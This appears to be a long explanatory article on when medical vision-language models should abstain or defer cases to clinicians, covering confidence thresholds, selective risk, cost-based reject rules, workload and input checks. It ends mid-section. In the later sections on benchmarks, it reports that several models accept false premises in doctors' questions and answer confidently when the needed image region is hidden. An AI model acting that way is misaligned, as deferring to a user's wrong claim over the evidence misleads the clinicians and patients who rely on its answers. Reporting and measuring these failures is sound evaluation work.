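# When a medical vision-language model should abstain and hand off to a clinician

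## What it means for a medical vision-language model to hand off a case

A medical vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes a medical image and text, such as a question or a patient's history, and answers in words. Its main clinical use so far is drafting radiology reports. Because these models make mistakes, someone has to decide which of their answers a hospital may use and which cases a clinician should decide instead. Handing off a case, or deferring it, means passing it to a clinician to decide. Abstaining means only giving no answer to all or part of a question, so a model can abstain without passing the case to anyone.

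VLMs rarely abstain on their own. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026), an audit of six VLMs on about 4,100 images, nearly all of them brain MRI slices, found that the models answered almost everything. Their average confidence on wrong answers ranged from 0.82 to 0.97 across the models. The decision to hand off therefore usually comes from a rule outside the model. The standard rule compares a confidence score with an acceptance threshold, accepts answers that score at or above it and refers the rest to a clinician. In *Answer or Defer*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) call this rule a deferral gate.

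### From a scan to a sentence

A VLM has two main parts: an image encoder that turns the picture into numbers, and a language model that uses those numbers and the question to write the answer. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes AIRead, a 2.6-billion-parameter Korean model for frontal chest X-rays. Its encoder locates regions that may be abnormal and assigns them to 61 categories of finding, and the language model writes a report from that output. In many other VLMs, the encoder passes on only numerical features of the image, without labeling any findings.

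The language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the image, the question and the text so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

p(answer | image, question) = p(token 1 | image, question) × p(token 2 | token 1, image, question) × …

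This product is hard to use as the probability of a diagnosis. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) points out that it describes the next piece of text and not the medical decision. For example, "No pneumothorax" and "There is no pneumothorax" mean the same thing, but the model splits its probability between them. (Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall that lets the lung collapse.) To recover a probability for the decision, an engineer has to list the possible answers, add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each, and rescale the results so that they sum to one.

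Users of an image classifier can skip this step. The classifier scores each disease on a fixed list, say 0.83 for pneumothorax and 0.10 for pneumonia, and a threshold can be applied directly to each score. However, it can't take questions about anything outside that list. Some current products have a similar design. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes software that marks suspected abnormalities on a chest X-ray, whereas a VLM would write sentences about them.

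A VLM can also write a number beside its answer to indicate its confidence, called its stated confidence. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues asked each model for one option and a number from 0 to 100, then extracted the number from the reply. The model generates this number token by token, just as it generates the answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that a model that writes "90" is right 90% of the time.

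### One chest radiograph, four outcomes

Suppose a 70-year-old man arrives breathless at an emergency department, and a radiographer takes one frontal chest X-ray at the bedside. The doctor asks the VLM whether the X-ray shows a pneumothorax, a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) or pneumonia.

In the simplest outcome the model answers all three parts, every answer clears the threshold, and the system accepts them.

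The system may instead request more information. A shadow at the top of the right lung could be an old scar, and an earlier film would show whether it is. The case stays open while someone looks for that film, so the rule must set how long a breathless patient can wait for it and who takes over if it can't be found.

The model may also abstain on a single finding. For example, a fold of skin can look like the edge of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), so the system reports the effusion, reports no pneumonia and gives no answer on pneumothorax. A hurried doctor may take the missing answer to mean that there is no pneumothorax, so the report has to state that the question is open, and the system has to send it to someone. Abstaining on a single finding also requires a separate confidence for each finding, because one figure for the whole report can't show which finding is in doubt. Tang and Chen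 build separate confidences into their design for this reason.

Finally, the system may hand off the whole case, perhaps because the film cuts off the tops of the lungs. A radiologist then reads it from scratch. Someone must still decide how high the case goes in the radiologist's queue and whether the radiologist sees the model's draft.

### Two arrangements around the same threshold

The effect of an accepted answer on a patient depends on whether a clinician reviews the case. Under unreviewed acceptance, the hospital uses the answer without a clinician checking it. Under assisted reading, a clinician decides every case and sees the model's answer unless the system withholds it.

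Suppose a model reads 1,000 radiographs and 600 of its answers pass the threshold, 30 of them wrong. If no one reviews the accepted answers, the 30 errors go into patients' records, and radiologists read only the other 400 films. A higher threshold would normally let fewer errors through but leave radiologists more films to read.

Under assisted reading, the radiologists read all 1,000 films and see drafts for 600. If they correct 20 of the 30 wrong drafts, ten errors remain. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, might also lead them to accept a wrong draft on a film they would have read correctly alone. Since the radiologists already read every film, a higher threshold only reduces the number of drafts they see, and the lost drafts include good ones that might have drawn attention to something they missed.

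Unreviewed acceptance and assisted reading also save work in different ways. *Adapt or Calibrate* (2026), a study of medical image question answering, measures the review work a model can remove by the answers a site can accept without review, rather than by the model's accuracy. That is the right measure for unreviewed acceptance, but in assisted reading clinicians still read every case, so the saving is time per case. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* reports that five radiologists saved an average of 14 seconds per image when they read 758 chest X-rays with AIRead's drafts.

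The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering a similar distinction. In August 2026 it issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which outlines a possible framework for judging risk on two axes. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), one axis runs from software that only supplies information to software that acts by itself, and the other is the consequence of relying on a wrong output. The discussion paper asks for comments and sets no requirements.

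### Ten cases and four measures

The table shows ten invented radiographs. The model answers whether each one shows a pneumothorax, and every answer gets two confidence scores, A and B.

| Case | Pneumothorax in truth | Model's answer | Result | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Right | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Right | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| 3 | Yes | No | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.93 |
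| 4 | Yes | No | Wrong | 0.6 | 0.91 |
| 5 | No | Yes | Wrong | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| 6 | No | No | Right | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 7 | No | No | Right | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 8 | No | No | Right | 0.8 | 0.97 |
| 9 | No | No | Right | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| 10 | No | No | Right | 0.6 | 0.96 |

Coverage is the share of all cases in which the system accepts the model's answer. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted answers only:

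coverage = accepted answers ÷ all cases

selective risk = wrong accepted answers ÷ accepted answers

A threshold of 0.8 on score A accepts five answers (cases 1, 3, 6, 7 and 8), one of which is wrong, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is 20%. A threshold of 0.95 on score B accepts seven answers, all of them right, so coverage is 70% and selective risk is zero. Lowering that threshold to 0.93 adds case 3, which is wrong, and raises coverage to 80% and selective risk to 12.5%. Accepting every answer gives a selective risk of 30% with either score.

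Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Score A is perfectly calibrated because four of the five answers at 0.8 are right, and so are three of the five at 0.6. Score B is badly overconfident because it averages 0.96 on answers that are right 70% of the time.

Ranking ability is how well a score places right answers above wrong ones, and it is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Score B puts the right answer higher in all 21, for an AUROC of 1. Score A does so in eight pairs, ties in ten and gets three the wrong way round, for an AUROC of 13/21, or 0.62.

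Suppose the hospital has an error budget of 10%, the highest selective risk it will tolerate. With score A, which is well calibrated, no threshold meets the budget, so all ten cases go to a clinician. With score B, which is overconfident, the hospital can accept all seven correct answers and hand off only the three wrong ones. In the extreme case, a model that gave every answer a score of 0.7 would be perfectly calibrated on these ten films, but its scores couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

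Rescaling can't fix score A because, as Sabbaghziarani and colleagues note, a recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the achievable coverage unchanged. Score B would still be worth recalibrating if a clinician is going to see the numbers, because 0.93 beside a missed pneumothorax looks like near certainty.

Poor ranking also occurs in real models. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested eight openly available VLMs on brain MRI slices, asking whether each slice showed a tumour or gross abnormality. The stated confidence of one general-purpose model, Gemma-4-12B, averaged 0.969 when it correctly answered yes and 0.970 when it incorrectly answered yes. At a 10% error budget, the best threshold for that model accepted 24.4% of the slices from patients previously treated for glioma, a brain tumour. No other model exceeded 2.5%. These figures are generous because the researchers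 chose each threshold after seeing which answers were right.

Selective risk counts all errors equally, even though they affect patients differently. A false negative is a report of no disease in someone who has it, as in cases 3 and 4, where a patient with a collapsed lung might be sent home. A false positive is a report of disease in someone who doesn't have it, as in case 5, where the patient might have an unnecessary CT scan or even a drain inserted through the chest wall. A threshold of 0.8 on score A gives a selective risk of 20%, but only two of the five accepted patients have a pneumothorax, and the model missed one of them.

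The denominator matters just as much in published figures. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective study of 30,724 breast screening examinations in Norway. The study used commercial software that rates cancer risk from images, not a VLM. If only the scans it rated high-risk had gone to a radiologist, human reading would have fallen by about 70%, and the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening detected. The 70% is much like coverage, but the 2.7% is a share of cancers rather than of accepted scans. Few women who attend screening have cancer, so the selective risk for missed cancers would be far lower than 2.7%. The 2.7% also excludes interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds.

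### What the models do at the end of 2026

Radiology accounts for 76% of the 1,430 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The leading use of medical VLMs is drafting reports, especially on chest X-rays. Kim (2026) reports in *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval* that South Korea approved one such product, Deepnoid's M4CXR, in June 2026.

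Several American products are at an earlier stage. The FDA had given its breakthrough designation to Cognita's chest X-ray model by March (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*) and to Harrison.ai's drafting software by November. The designation does not permit a company to sell its device. According to Harrison.ai's own announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), 16% of designated devices have won marketing authorisation. Harrison.ai's software remains investigational, and a radiologist reviews and approves every report. In a pilot study, the company's drafts cut reporting time by 49%.

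The largest recent comparison also comes from a vendor. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports preliminary results from Aidoc on more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Specialists who did not know which reports had used Aidoc's drafts found discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with drafts and 4.4% of those written without. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%. These results are encouraging for assisted reading, but they don't show how the drafts would perform without a radiologist, because one read every case. The Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology calls the accuracy, reliability and clinical utility of such drafting systems uncertain in its position statement, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports*. The statement draws on twenty radiologists who reviewed 60 cases with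 an earlier tool, KARA-CXR version 1.0.0.3.

Accepting an AI system's output without review is already officially cleared for some tasks narrower than drafting a full report. In September 2026, for example, a system from the Berlin company Vara received European certification to report clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*).

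### The decisions behind a hand-off rule

A hospital that wants a hand-off rule has to settle the following, in roughly this order:

1. Which errors it will tolerate and how many, and when a clinician's review is worth its cost.
2. Which images and questions the model should not answer, however confident it is.
3. Which score will serve as the measure of the model's confidence.
4. Where to set the acceptance threshold, using labelled cases of its own.
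5. Which cases a clinician reads better than the model.
6. Whether the rule still holds at other hospitals, on other scanners and for other groups of patients.
7. How to protect clinicians from following a wrong answer.
8. What clinicians should see when the system withholds an answer.
9. What test the model, the rule and the clinicians must pass together before launch.
10. Who watches the system in use, and what would make them switch it off.

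## Deciding which errors are tolerable and when review is worth its cost

Reviewing a case takes a clinician's time, and the clinician may also get it wrong. A hospital therefore has to decide how doubtful an answer must be to justify a review. In 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out a general answer for pattern recognition systems, which is now known as the reject option. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow with solving two versions of the problem, one with a fixed penalty for each abstention and one with a cap on how often the system may abstain.

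In the fixed-cost version, the system abstains when answering has a higher expected cost than abstaining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for a yes-or-no question. If a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs 0.2, the system answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between.

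### The rule for unreviewed acceptance

In a hospital, the cost of abstaining has two parts: the clinician's time and the clinician's mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, allow for both. Suppose a wrong answer costs C, a review costs r, and the clinician errs with probability h. If the model's answer has a probability p of being wrong, then:

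expected cost of accepting = p × C

expected cost of handing off = r + h × C

Accepting is cheaper when p × C is less than r + h × C. Dividing by C gives the rule:

accept when p < h + r/C

Suppose clinicians err on 4% of cases, and let one reading be the unit of measurement, so r = 1. If preventing one error is worth 50 readings, the limit is 4% + 1/50, or 6%. If it is worth 500 readings, the limit is 4% + 1/500, or 4.2%.

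The term r/C is the extra risk of error worth accepting to save one reading. As errors become more serious, C rises and r/C shrinks, so the limit approaches the clinician's own error rate but never falls below it. If the model has a 3% chance of being wrong and the clinician a 4% chance, handing off uses a reading and makes an error more likely.

The rule applies to answers accepted without review, because in assisted reading the clinician spends the time on every case anyway. It also uses the same h for every case, although clinicians find some films much harder than others.

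Chow's rule also needs a true probability of error, and a VLM's stated confidence often isn't one. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule stops giving the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong. But the hospital only needs to know which side of the limit each case falls on, so an overconfident score that ranks cases well, like score B earlier, can still work once labelled cases show which score matches the limit.

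### From a limit on each case to an error budget

The 6% limit applies to the most doubtful answer the hospital will accept. The error budget is an average over all accepted answers, so the two numbers can differ widely. The table shows a hypothetical day with 1,000 radiographs.

| Chance the model is wrong | Radiographs | Errors if the hospital accepts the answers | Errors if clinicians read the films |
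|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 6 | 24 |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 8 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 4 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 4 |

With a limit of 6%, the hospital accepts the first 800 answers, of which 16 are wrong, so the selective risk is 2%. Clinicians read the other 200 films and make eight errors. That makes 24 errors in total, compared with 40 if clinicians read every film and 56 if the hospital accepts every answer. If an error costs 50 and a review costs 1, the day's total cost is 1,400 under the rule, 3,000 with clinicians alone and 2,800 with the model alone.

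Suppose the policy sets the error budget at 6%. The selective risk of all 1,000 answers together is only 5.6%, so the hospital could accept every one, including the 100 that each have a 30% chance of being wrong. For this day's films, a 2% budget matches a 6% limit on each answer's chance of being wrong.

A hospital can set a cost for abstaining, fix an error budget and accept as many answers as the budget allows, or fix the coverage and minimize the selective risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that in all three cases the best policy is to accept answers whose expected cost of error is below some cut-off. When the hospital starts from an error budget, the cut-off is never lower than the budget.

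Published error budgets are a poor guide to what a hospital should tolerate. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested budgets of 5%, 10% and 20% on brain MRI slices, but describe them as stress tests rather than clinical thresholds. At 5%, no threshold on stated confidence allowed any of the eight VLMs to accept a slice from the glioma patients. A hospital with that budget would have to send every such slice to a clinician. Loosening the budget to make the model useful would be a mistake, because the hospital should decide which errors it can tolerate before it judges whether the model is useful.

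### Separate limits for "normal" and "abnormal"

So far every error has cost the same. In cancer screening, a miss can delay treatment by years, while a needless recall means more tests and some worry. Suppose a missed cancer costs 500 readings and a needless recall costs 10. Clinicians miss 4% of cancers and wrongly recall 4% of healthy patients. If p is now the probability that the patient has cancer, the three choices have these expected costs:

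accept "normal" = 500 × p

accept "abnormal" = 10 × (1 − p)

hand off = 1 + 0.04 × 500 × p + 0.04 × 10 × (1 − p)

Accepting "normal" costs least when p is below 0.29%, and accepting "abnormal" costs least when p is above 29%. Clinicians read the cases in between. If both errors cost 500, clinicians would read every case with p between 4.2% and 95.8%.

The limit for "normal" is now far below the clinicians' error rate of 4%, which the simple rule would never allow, because most of the clinicians' errors on these patients do little harm. For a patient with a 1% chance of cancer, accepting "normal" has an expected loss of 5. A review has an expected loss of about 1.6, because the clinician's most likely mistake is a needless recall.

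The limit for "abnormal" accepts a recall that has a 71% chance of being needless, which is close to the false-alarm rate in existing screening programmes. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes Dutch data in which having two radiologists read each mammogram led to 23.9 recalls and 6.7 detected cancers per 1,000 women, so 72% of recalls were false alarms.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes both one-sided and two-sided designs for mammography software, which scores images and is not a VLM. One-sided systems only clear the lowest-risk examinations, between 20% and 70% of the total, while two-sided systems also recall the highest-risk women automatically. The Dutch researchers simulated a two-sided design on past examinations. The software decided 38% of them alone, and recall and cancer detection stayed about the same. It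 would also have made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist. Sarah Verboom, who led the study, suggested that people might find it more acceptable if radiologists checked those recalls as well.

Treating more mammograms as normal without review reduces radiologists' reading but can miss more cancers. The Norwegian study *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* used software to score the risk of cancer in 122,969 past examinations on a scale of 1 to 10. Treating scores of 1 to 5 as normal would have halved the reading and lowered the detection rate from 0.61% to 0.60%. That is a loss of about 12 cancers, or one for every 5,000 unread examinations, although the rates are rounded and the true loss could be nearly double that or close to zero. Treating scores of 1 to 9 as normal would have lowered the detection rate to 0.53%, a loss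 of about 100 cancers.

### What a missed cancer is worth

The ratio of 500 to 10 was invented, and real estimates vary widely. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 72 patients and 50 professionals to choose between two versions of a CT scan for bowel cancer. One version found one more cancer per 5,000 people but usually gave more false alarms. The researchers varied the number of false alarms to find the most that each person would accept. The median professional accepted 1,250 false alarms for one more cancer found, and the median patient accepted 4,250, the most on offer, so the patients' true median may be higher.

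Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,018 UK adults for *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* and found a much lower ratio. In their statistical model, one false negative weighed about as much as 11 false positives. But the survey listed cancer deaths separately, and one death weighed as much as roughly 140 false positives. Much of the gap between the studies may come from how the researchers asked the question, so a hospital shouldn't copy either ratio without checking what people thought they were trading.

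Health economists use a common unit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), equal to one year of life in full health. The review *Disutility associated with cancer screening programs* found estimates of the harm from a false-positive breast screen ranging from zero to 0.26 QALYs. At £20,000 per QALY, a threshold that British evaluations use, the harm is valued at between £0 and £5,200.

The value put on a quality-adjusted life year (QALY) can determine which reading arrangement looks best. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* modelled the UK breast screening programme and found that replacing both human readers with AI was the best value if a QALY was valued at £20,000. Keeping both readers and adding AI produced the largest health gain, but each extra QALY cost £317,423.

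Many people object that a missed cancer and a radiologist's time can't be measured on the same scale. Franc and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to weigh consequences measured in different units, and 27 of Boone's 72 patients refused every trade-off they were offered. An error budget seems to avoid this problem because nobody has to state how much radiologist time it is worth spending to prevent a missed cancer.

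But any error limit implies a trade-off between errors and clinician readings. Rearranging the first rule gives C = r ÷ (limit − h). A hospital that accepts answers with up to a 5% chance of error, when its clinicians err 4% of the time, implicitly treats one error as equal to 100 readings. Sending every case to clinicians doesn't avoid the trade-off either, since in the invented day's work it leads to 40 errors instead of 24. Some people may refuse to make such trades because they don't have the harms in mind. When Boone and colleagues explained the harms of false alarms again to people who had refused to trade on cancer, about a third changed their minds.

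The objection applies more strongly to false precision. Under the simple rule, a tenfold increase in C lowers the limit only from 6% to 4.2%, so a rough estimate of C is enough. The limit for "normal" is much more sensitive. If a missed cancer is counted as equivalent to 5,000 readings instead of 500, it drops from 0.29% to 0.03%, and far fewer answers may qualify. A hospital should therefore run the calculation over the range of values that its staff and patients would defend, and see whether the policy changes.

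### When clinicians can't read everything

All of this assumes that clinicians have time to read whatever the rule hands off. With C at 500, the limit of 4.2% hands off 400 of the 1,000 radiographs a day. If the radiologists can read only 300, the backlog grows by 100 a day. After ten days, 1,000 radiographs are waiting, and a new one will wait more than three days to be read. Moving urgent radiographs to the front protects some patients but doesn't shorten the queue, and one showing a collapsed lung that no one suspected may still be near the back.

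The hospital could instead accept some of the model's answers that it would prefer to have checked. The radiologists would read the 200 most doubtful films and half of the 200 films with a 5% chance of error, and the hospital would accept the model's answers on the other 100. The model would get about five of those wrong where clinicians would have got four wrong, so clearing the queue this way would add about one error a day. This is the capped version of Chow's problem. The cap has to match the period in which the work must be done. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) points out that balancing the workload over a month is not the same as balancing it daily.

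The hospital can use the same figures to value extra staff. Each extra reading of a film with a 5% chance of error lowers that chance by one percentage point, which is worth 5 when an error costs 500. The hospital should therefore be willing to pay up to five times the normal cost of a reading. Finding radiologists to do the extra readings may be difficult in the UK. ICT&health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* puts the shortage of clinical radiologists at 29%, or nearly 2,000 people, and reports a forecast of 39% by 2029.

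Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, adjust the limit to the queue by adding the cost of the delay each review causes to the cost of the review itself. Suppose each film costs 0.05 for every reading slot it waits, and 39 films are ahead of a new one. The new film spends 40 slots in the queue, including its own, which adds 2 to the review cost of 1. With C at 50 and clinicians erring on 4% of cases, the limit rises from 6% to 10%.

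The logic is sound if the delay does that much harm, but it means a patient who arrives on a busy night gets a less reliable answer than one who arrives on a quiet morning. A hospital that adopts a moving limit should set a ceiling that applies however long the queue is. Saketos and colleagues tested their method on text questions with language models and assumed that the experts were always right, so its value for radiology is still unknown.

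Using the model for fewer tasks reduces clinicians' workload only where the model creates work. If radiologists used to read every chest X-ray, removing the model returns all that work to them. In breast screening, by contrast, software that flags more women leads to more recalls and more meetings to settle disagreements. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated AI as one of two readers on 275,900 examinations. The share needing a further human decision rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, though total human workload still fell by 30% to 45%.

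That saving can disappear if recalls rise. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimated that an increase in recalls from 3.2% to 5.5% would raise radiologists' work in the Norwegian programme from 6.2 to 10.8 person-years. This added work exceeds the time saved by replacing one of the two readers. In a 2026 trial in which no human read the low-risk mammograms, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose by 15.2%, but Cancer.fr (2026) reports that recalls also rose by 14.8%. A programme with similar results could keep the automatic "normal" answers and restrict what the software may flag, though it might then miss some of the extra cancers.

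Hospitals that normally use two readers can also give safer cases a lighter review. In a randomised Swedish trial, software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist instead of two, so a clinician still saw every image. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screening rounds with the software, compared with 1.76 with standard double reading.

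### Who should set the values

The cost assigned to an error depends on whose losses are counted. *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making* (Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cheapest way for a healthcare organisation to read mammograms. It priced a missed cancer at the expected cost of a lawsuit and a false alarm at the cost of follow-up tests. Letting software close the lowest-risk cases saved 17.5% to 30.1% compared with radiologists alone. This calculation leaves out harm to patients who never sue, so a hospital that set C this way would choose too loose a limit.

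Clinicians know what each error leads to and can help measure their own error rate. They shouldn't set the ratio alone, though, since the professionals in Boone's study accepted less than a third as many false alarms as the patients did. Patients bear the harm, so their values should carry the most weight in comparing a miss with a needless recall. Those values are hard to learn by asking, because many people don't weigh benefits against harms. Only about a quarter of the people surveyed by Dennison and colleagues did so, while about two-thirds wanted screening almost regardless. Dennison and colleagues conclude that public health bodies must take responsibility for appraising the evidence.

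The hospital knows what a reading costs and how many its staff can do. A regulator can set outer bounds, as European certification does by letting Vara's system report only clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. Within those bounds, the hospital should publish the limit and the trade-offs behind it, such as counting one missed cancer as equal to 500 readings. Patients and staff can then dispute those trade-offs, which they could hardly do if they saw only a confidence threshold of 0.93.

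### Questions that always go to a clinician

The cost rule never produces a limit of zero as long as reviews cost something. The hospital therefore has to decide separately, before looking at any confidence score, whether to reserve a question for clinicians.

The clearest candidates for handoff are questions whose answers lead directly to an irreversible action. For the breathless man in the emergency department, the model might be allowed to report an effusion, but a doctor should decide whether to put a drain in his chest, however confident the model is. The same goes for questions that depend on facts the model doesn't have, such as what the patient wants or what the doctor found on examination. Mozannar and Sontag note that an expert may have such information. A score computed from the image and text can't make up for the model's lack of it.

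Rare and deadly conditions belong on the list because a hospital may see too few cases to show that the model's error rate is below the limit. Patients' wishes also count. Verboom said that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and a programme could respect that even where the software performs as well as a radiologist.

Reserving a question for clinicians takes their time and can add errors. If the model is wrong on 2% of the reserved cases and clinicians on 4%, sending clinicians 50 such cases a day requires 50 readings and adds an average of one error a day. The list of reserved questions should therefore be short and give a reason for each entry, and the hospital should remove an entry when its reason no longer holds.

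## Catching images and questions the model should not answer

A hospital can list its reserved questions in advance, but it can't predict which images will be faulty or which questions will be mistaken. A film may belong to another patient, or a doctor may ask about a collapsed left lung when the right one has collapsed. The system has to stop such cases before it compares a confidence score with the threshold, because a bad input doesn't reliably lower the score. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested four medical VLMs on chest X-rays, CT scans and retinal photographs with corrupted images, corrupted text, or images paired with the wrong text. Accuracy fell sharply, and scores based on how widely the model spread its probability across answers were only weakly related to whether an answer was right.

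### Six checks before the threshold

| Problem | How the system can detect it | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or damaged image | The file is absent, won't open or is almost uniformly grey | Ask the sender for the image again |
| Wrong body part or type of scan | The file header, or a small image classifier, disagrees with the order | Ask the sender for the right image |
| Poor image quality | Software measures resolution and blur and looks for missing anatomy | Repeat the image, or hand off if the patient can't wait |
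| Image and text that don't match | Patient number, date or side of the body differs between the two | Ask the sender which is right |
| False premise in the question | The model's answer to a neutral question contradicts the premise | Return the question with the conflict marked, and hand off if it remains |
| Task outside the approved use | The scan, patient or question is not on a written list of permitted uses | Hand off |

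Most of these checks need only ordinary software. *MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a clinical system confirm that an image is present and check its file integrity, resolution, type and metadata before calling the VLM. If a check fails, the system returns a fixed refusal instead of relying on the VLM to notice that the image is unusable.

VLMs are poor at noticing imaging artefacts. *Medical VLMs Falter Under Common Imaging Artefacts* summarises tests by Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) on MRI, X-rays and OCT, a type of scan used mainly on the eye. Weak artefacts lowered the models' accuracy, and the models generally failed to detect strong ones. Prompting the models to warn about poor image quality helped in some cases, but with trade-offs in sensitivity.

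The hospital also has to decide how bad an image must be before the system rejects it. Jiang and colleagues blurred 300 images, each up to 1,024 pixels on its longest side. On the questions that needed the image, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy was 65.9% with sharp images and 65.2% with a blur setting of 2 pixels, but it fell to 56.4% at 4 pixels and 47.6% at 8. A hospital could run the same test on its own films and set the limit where accuracy starts to drop. If the breathless man's film cuts off the tops of his lungs, a radiographer can usually take another, but if he is too unstable for that, a radiologist should read the existing film.

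A sharp film of the wrong patient passes every image-quality check. *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of medical visual question answering, found that mismatches between image and text reduced accuracy more than any other fault it introduced. When they don't match, the system shouldn't guess which is wrong, since either guess could put a diagnosis in the wrong patient's record.

Hospitals need to check explicitly that each image and question falls within the model's approved use, because a VLM will answer almost anything. For example, AIRead reads frontal chest X-rays, so a hospital using it should send a side view straight to a radiologist. An X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner can pass all six checks and still be harder for the model to read.

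### How often models accept a false premise

Software can compare patient numbers, but a false premise is harder to find because it has to be checked against the image, which models don't do reliably. *Benchmarking and Mitigating the Impact of Noisy User Prompts in Medical VLMs* found that medical VLMs tend to follow what the user tells them, whether or not it is accurate.

MedVIGIL uses 300 cases from public collections of medical images and questions to measure the problem. Two radiologists annotated every case and wrote altered versions of its question, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The full set has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, each with five options. One option is a safe response, such as rejecting the premise or stating that the image doesn't show enough to answer. A fourth radiologist, from another institution, answered the same questions and had not helped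 write them.

In one case, a chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax at the top of the right lung, but the altered question is about the size of the left one. GPT-4o chose a size, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the premise. Other versions keep the original question but cover the part of the image needed to answer it with a grey rectangle, so the model should refuse to answer.

| Reader | Right on ordinary questions | Failed to reject a false premise | Refused when the key region was hidden | Composite score |
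|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent radiologist | 95.3% | 5.8% | 86.5% | 83.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.7% | 22.0% | 41.7% | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.0% | 22.3% | 13.5% | 66.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.0% | 37.2% | 28.1% | 63.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0% | 36.8% | 49.0% | 61.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B (medical) | 55.3% | 31.5% | 12.0% | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 53.0% | 37.0% | 44.1 |

Accuracy on ordinary questions poorly predicts the results in the other columns. Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on ordinary questions but accepted far more false premises. Failures were also more common where they could do the most harm. GPT-4o failed on 14.1% of false premises in the lowest-risk questions, such as those about scan type, and on 68.9% in questions about time-critical conditions. For Claude Opus 4.7, the failure rate rose from 4.2% to 28.4%.

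The composite score is the harmonic mean of the scores for capability, safety and grounding (use of the relevant part of the image). The grounding score is meant to reward refusal when the key region is hidden, but its formula takes accuracy with only the key region visible, subtracts the refusal rate with the region hidden, adds 50, adds the refusal rate back and halves the total. The refusal rate therefore has no effect on any score in the table, which is how Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came second while refusing only 13.5% of the time. A hospital should look at the separate columns rather than the composite.

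The gap between the models and the radiologist is large, but the human figure comes from one person with no time limit. The models might do better with room to reason, since they had to reply with a single letter and extended reasoning was switched off where the provider allowed it. But they might do worse on a ward, where a doctor's question doesn't come with a safe option to pick, as every test question did.

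A hospital can catch some false premises in doctors' questions by first asking the model a neutral question, such as whether there is a pneumothorax and on which side. If the model answers "right" but the doctor asked about a left pneumothorax, the system stops and shows the doctor the conflict. This only works when the model reads the image correctly, so it would miss a false premise if the model made the same mistake as the doctor.

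### A diagnosis for a lesion no one can see

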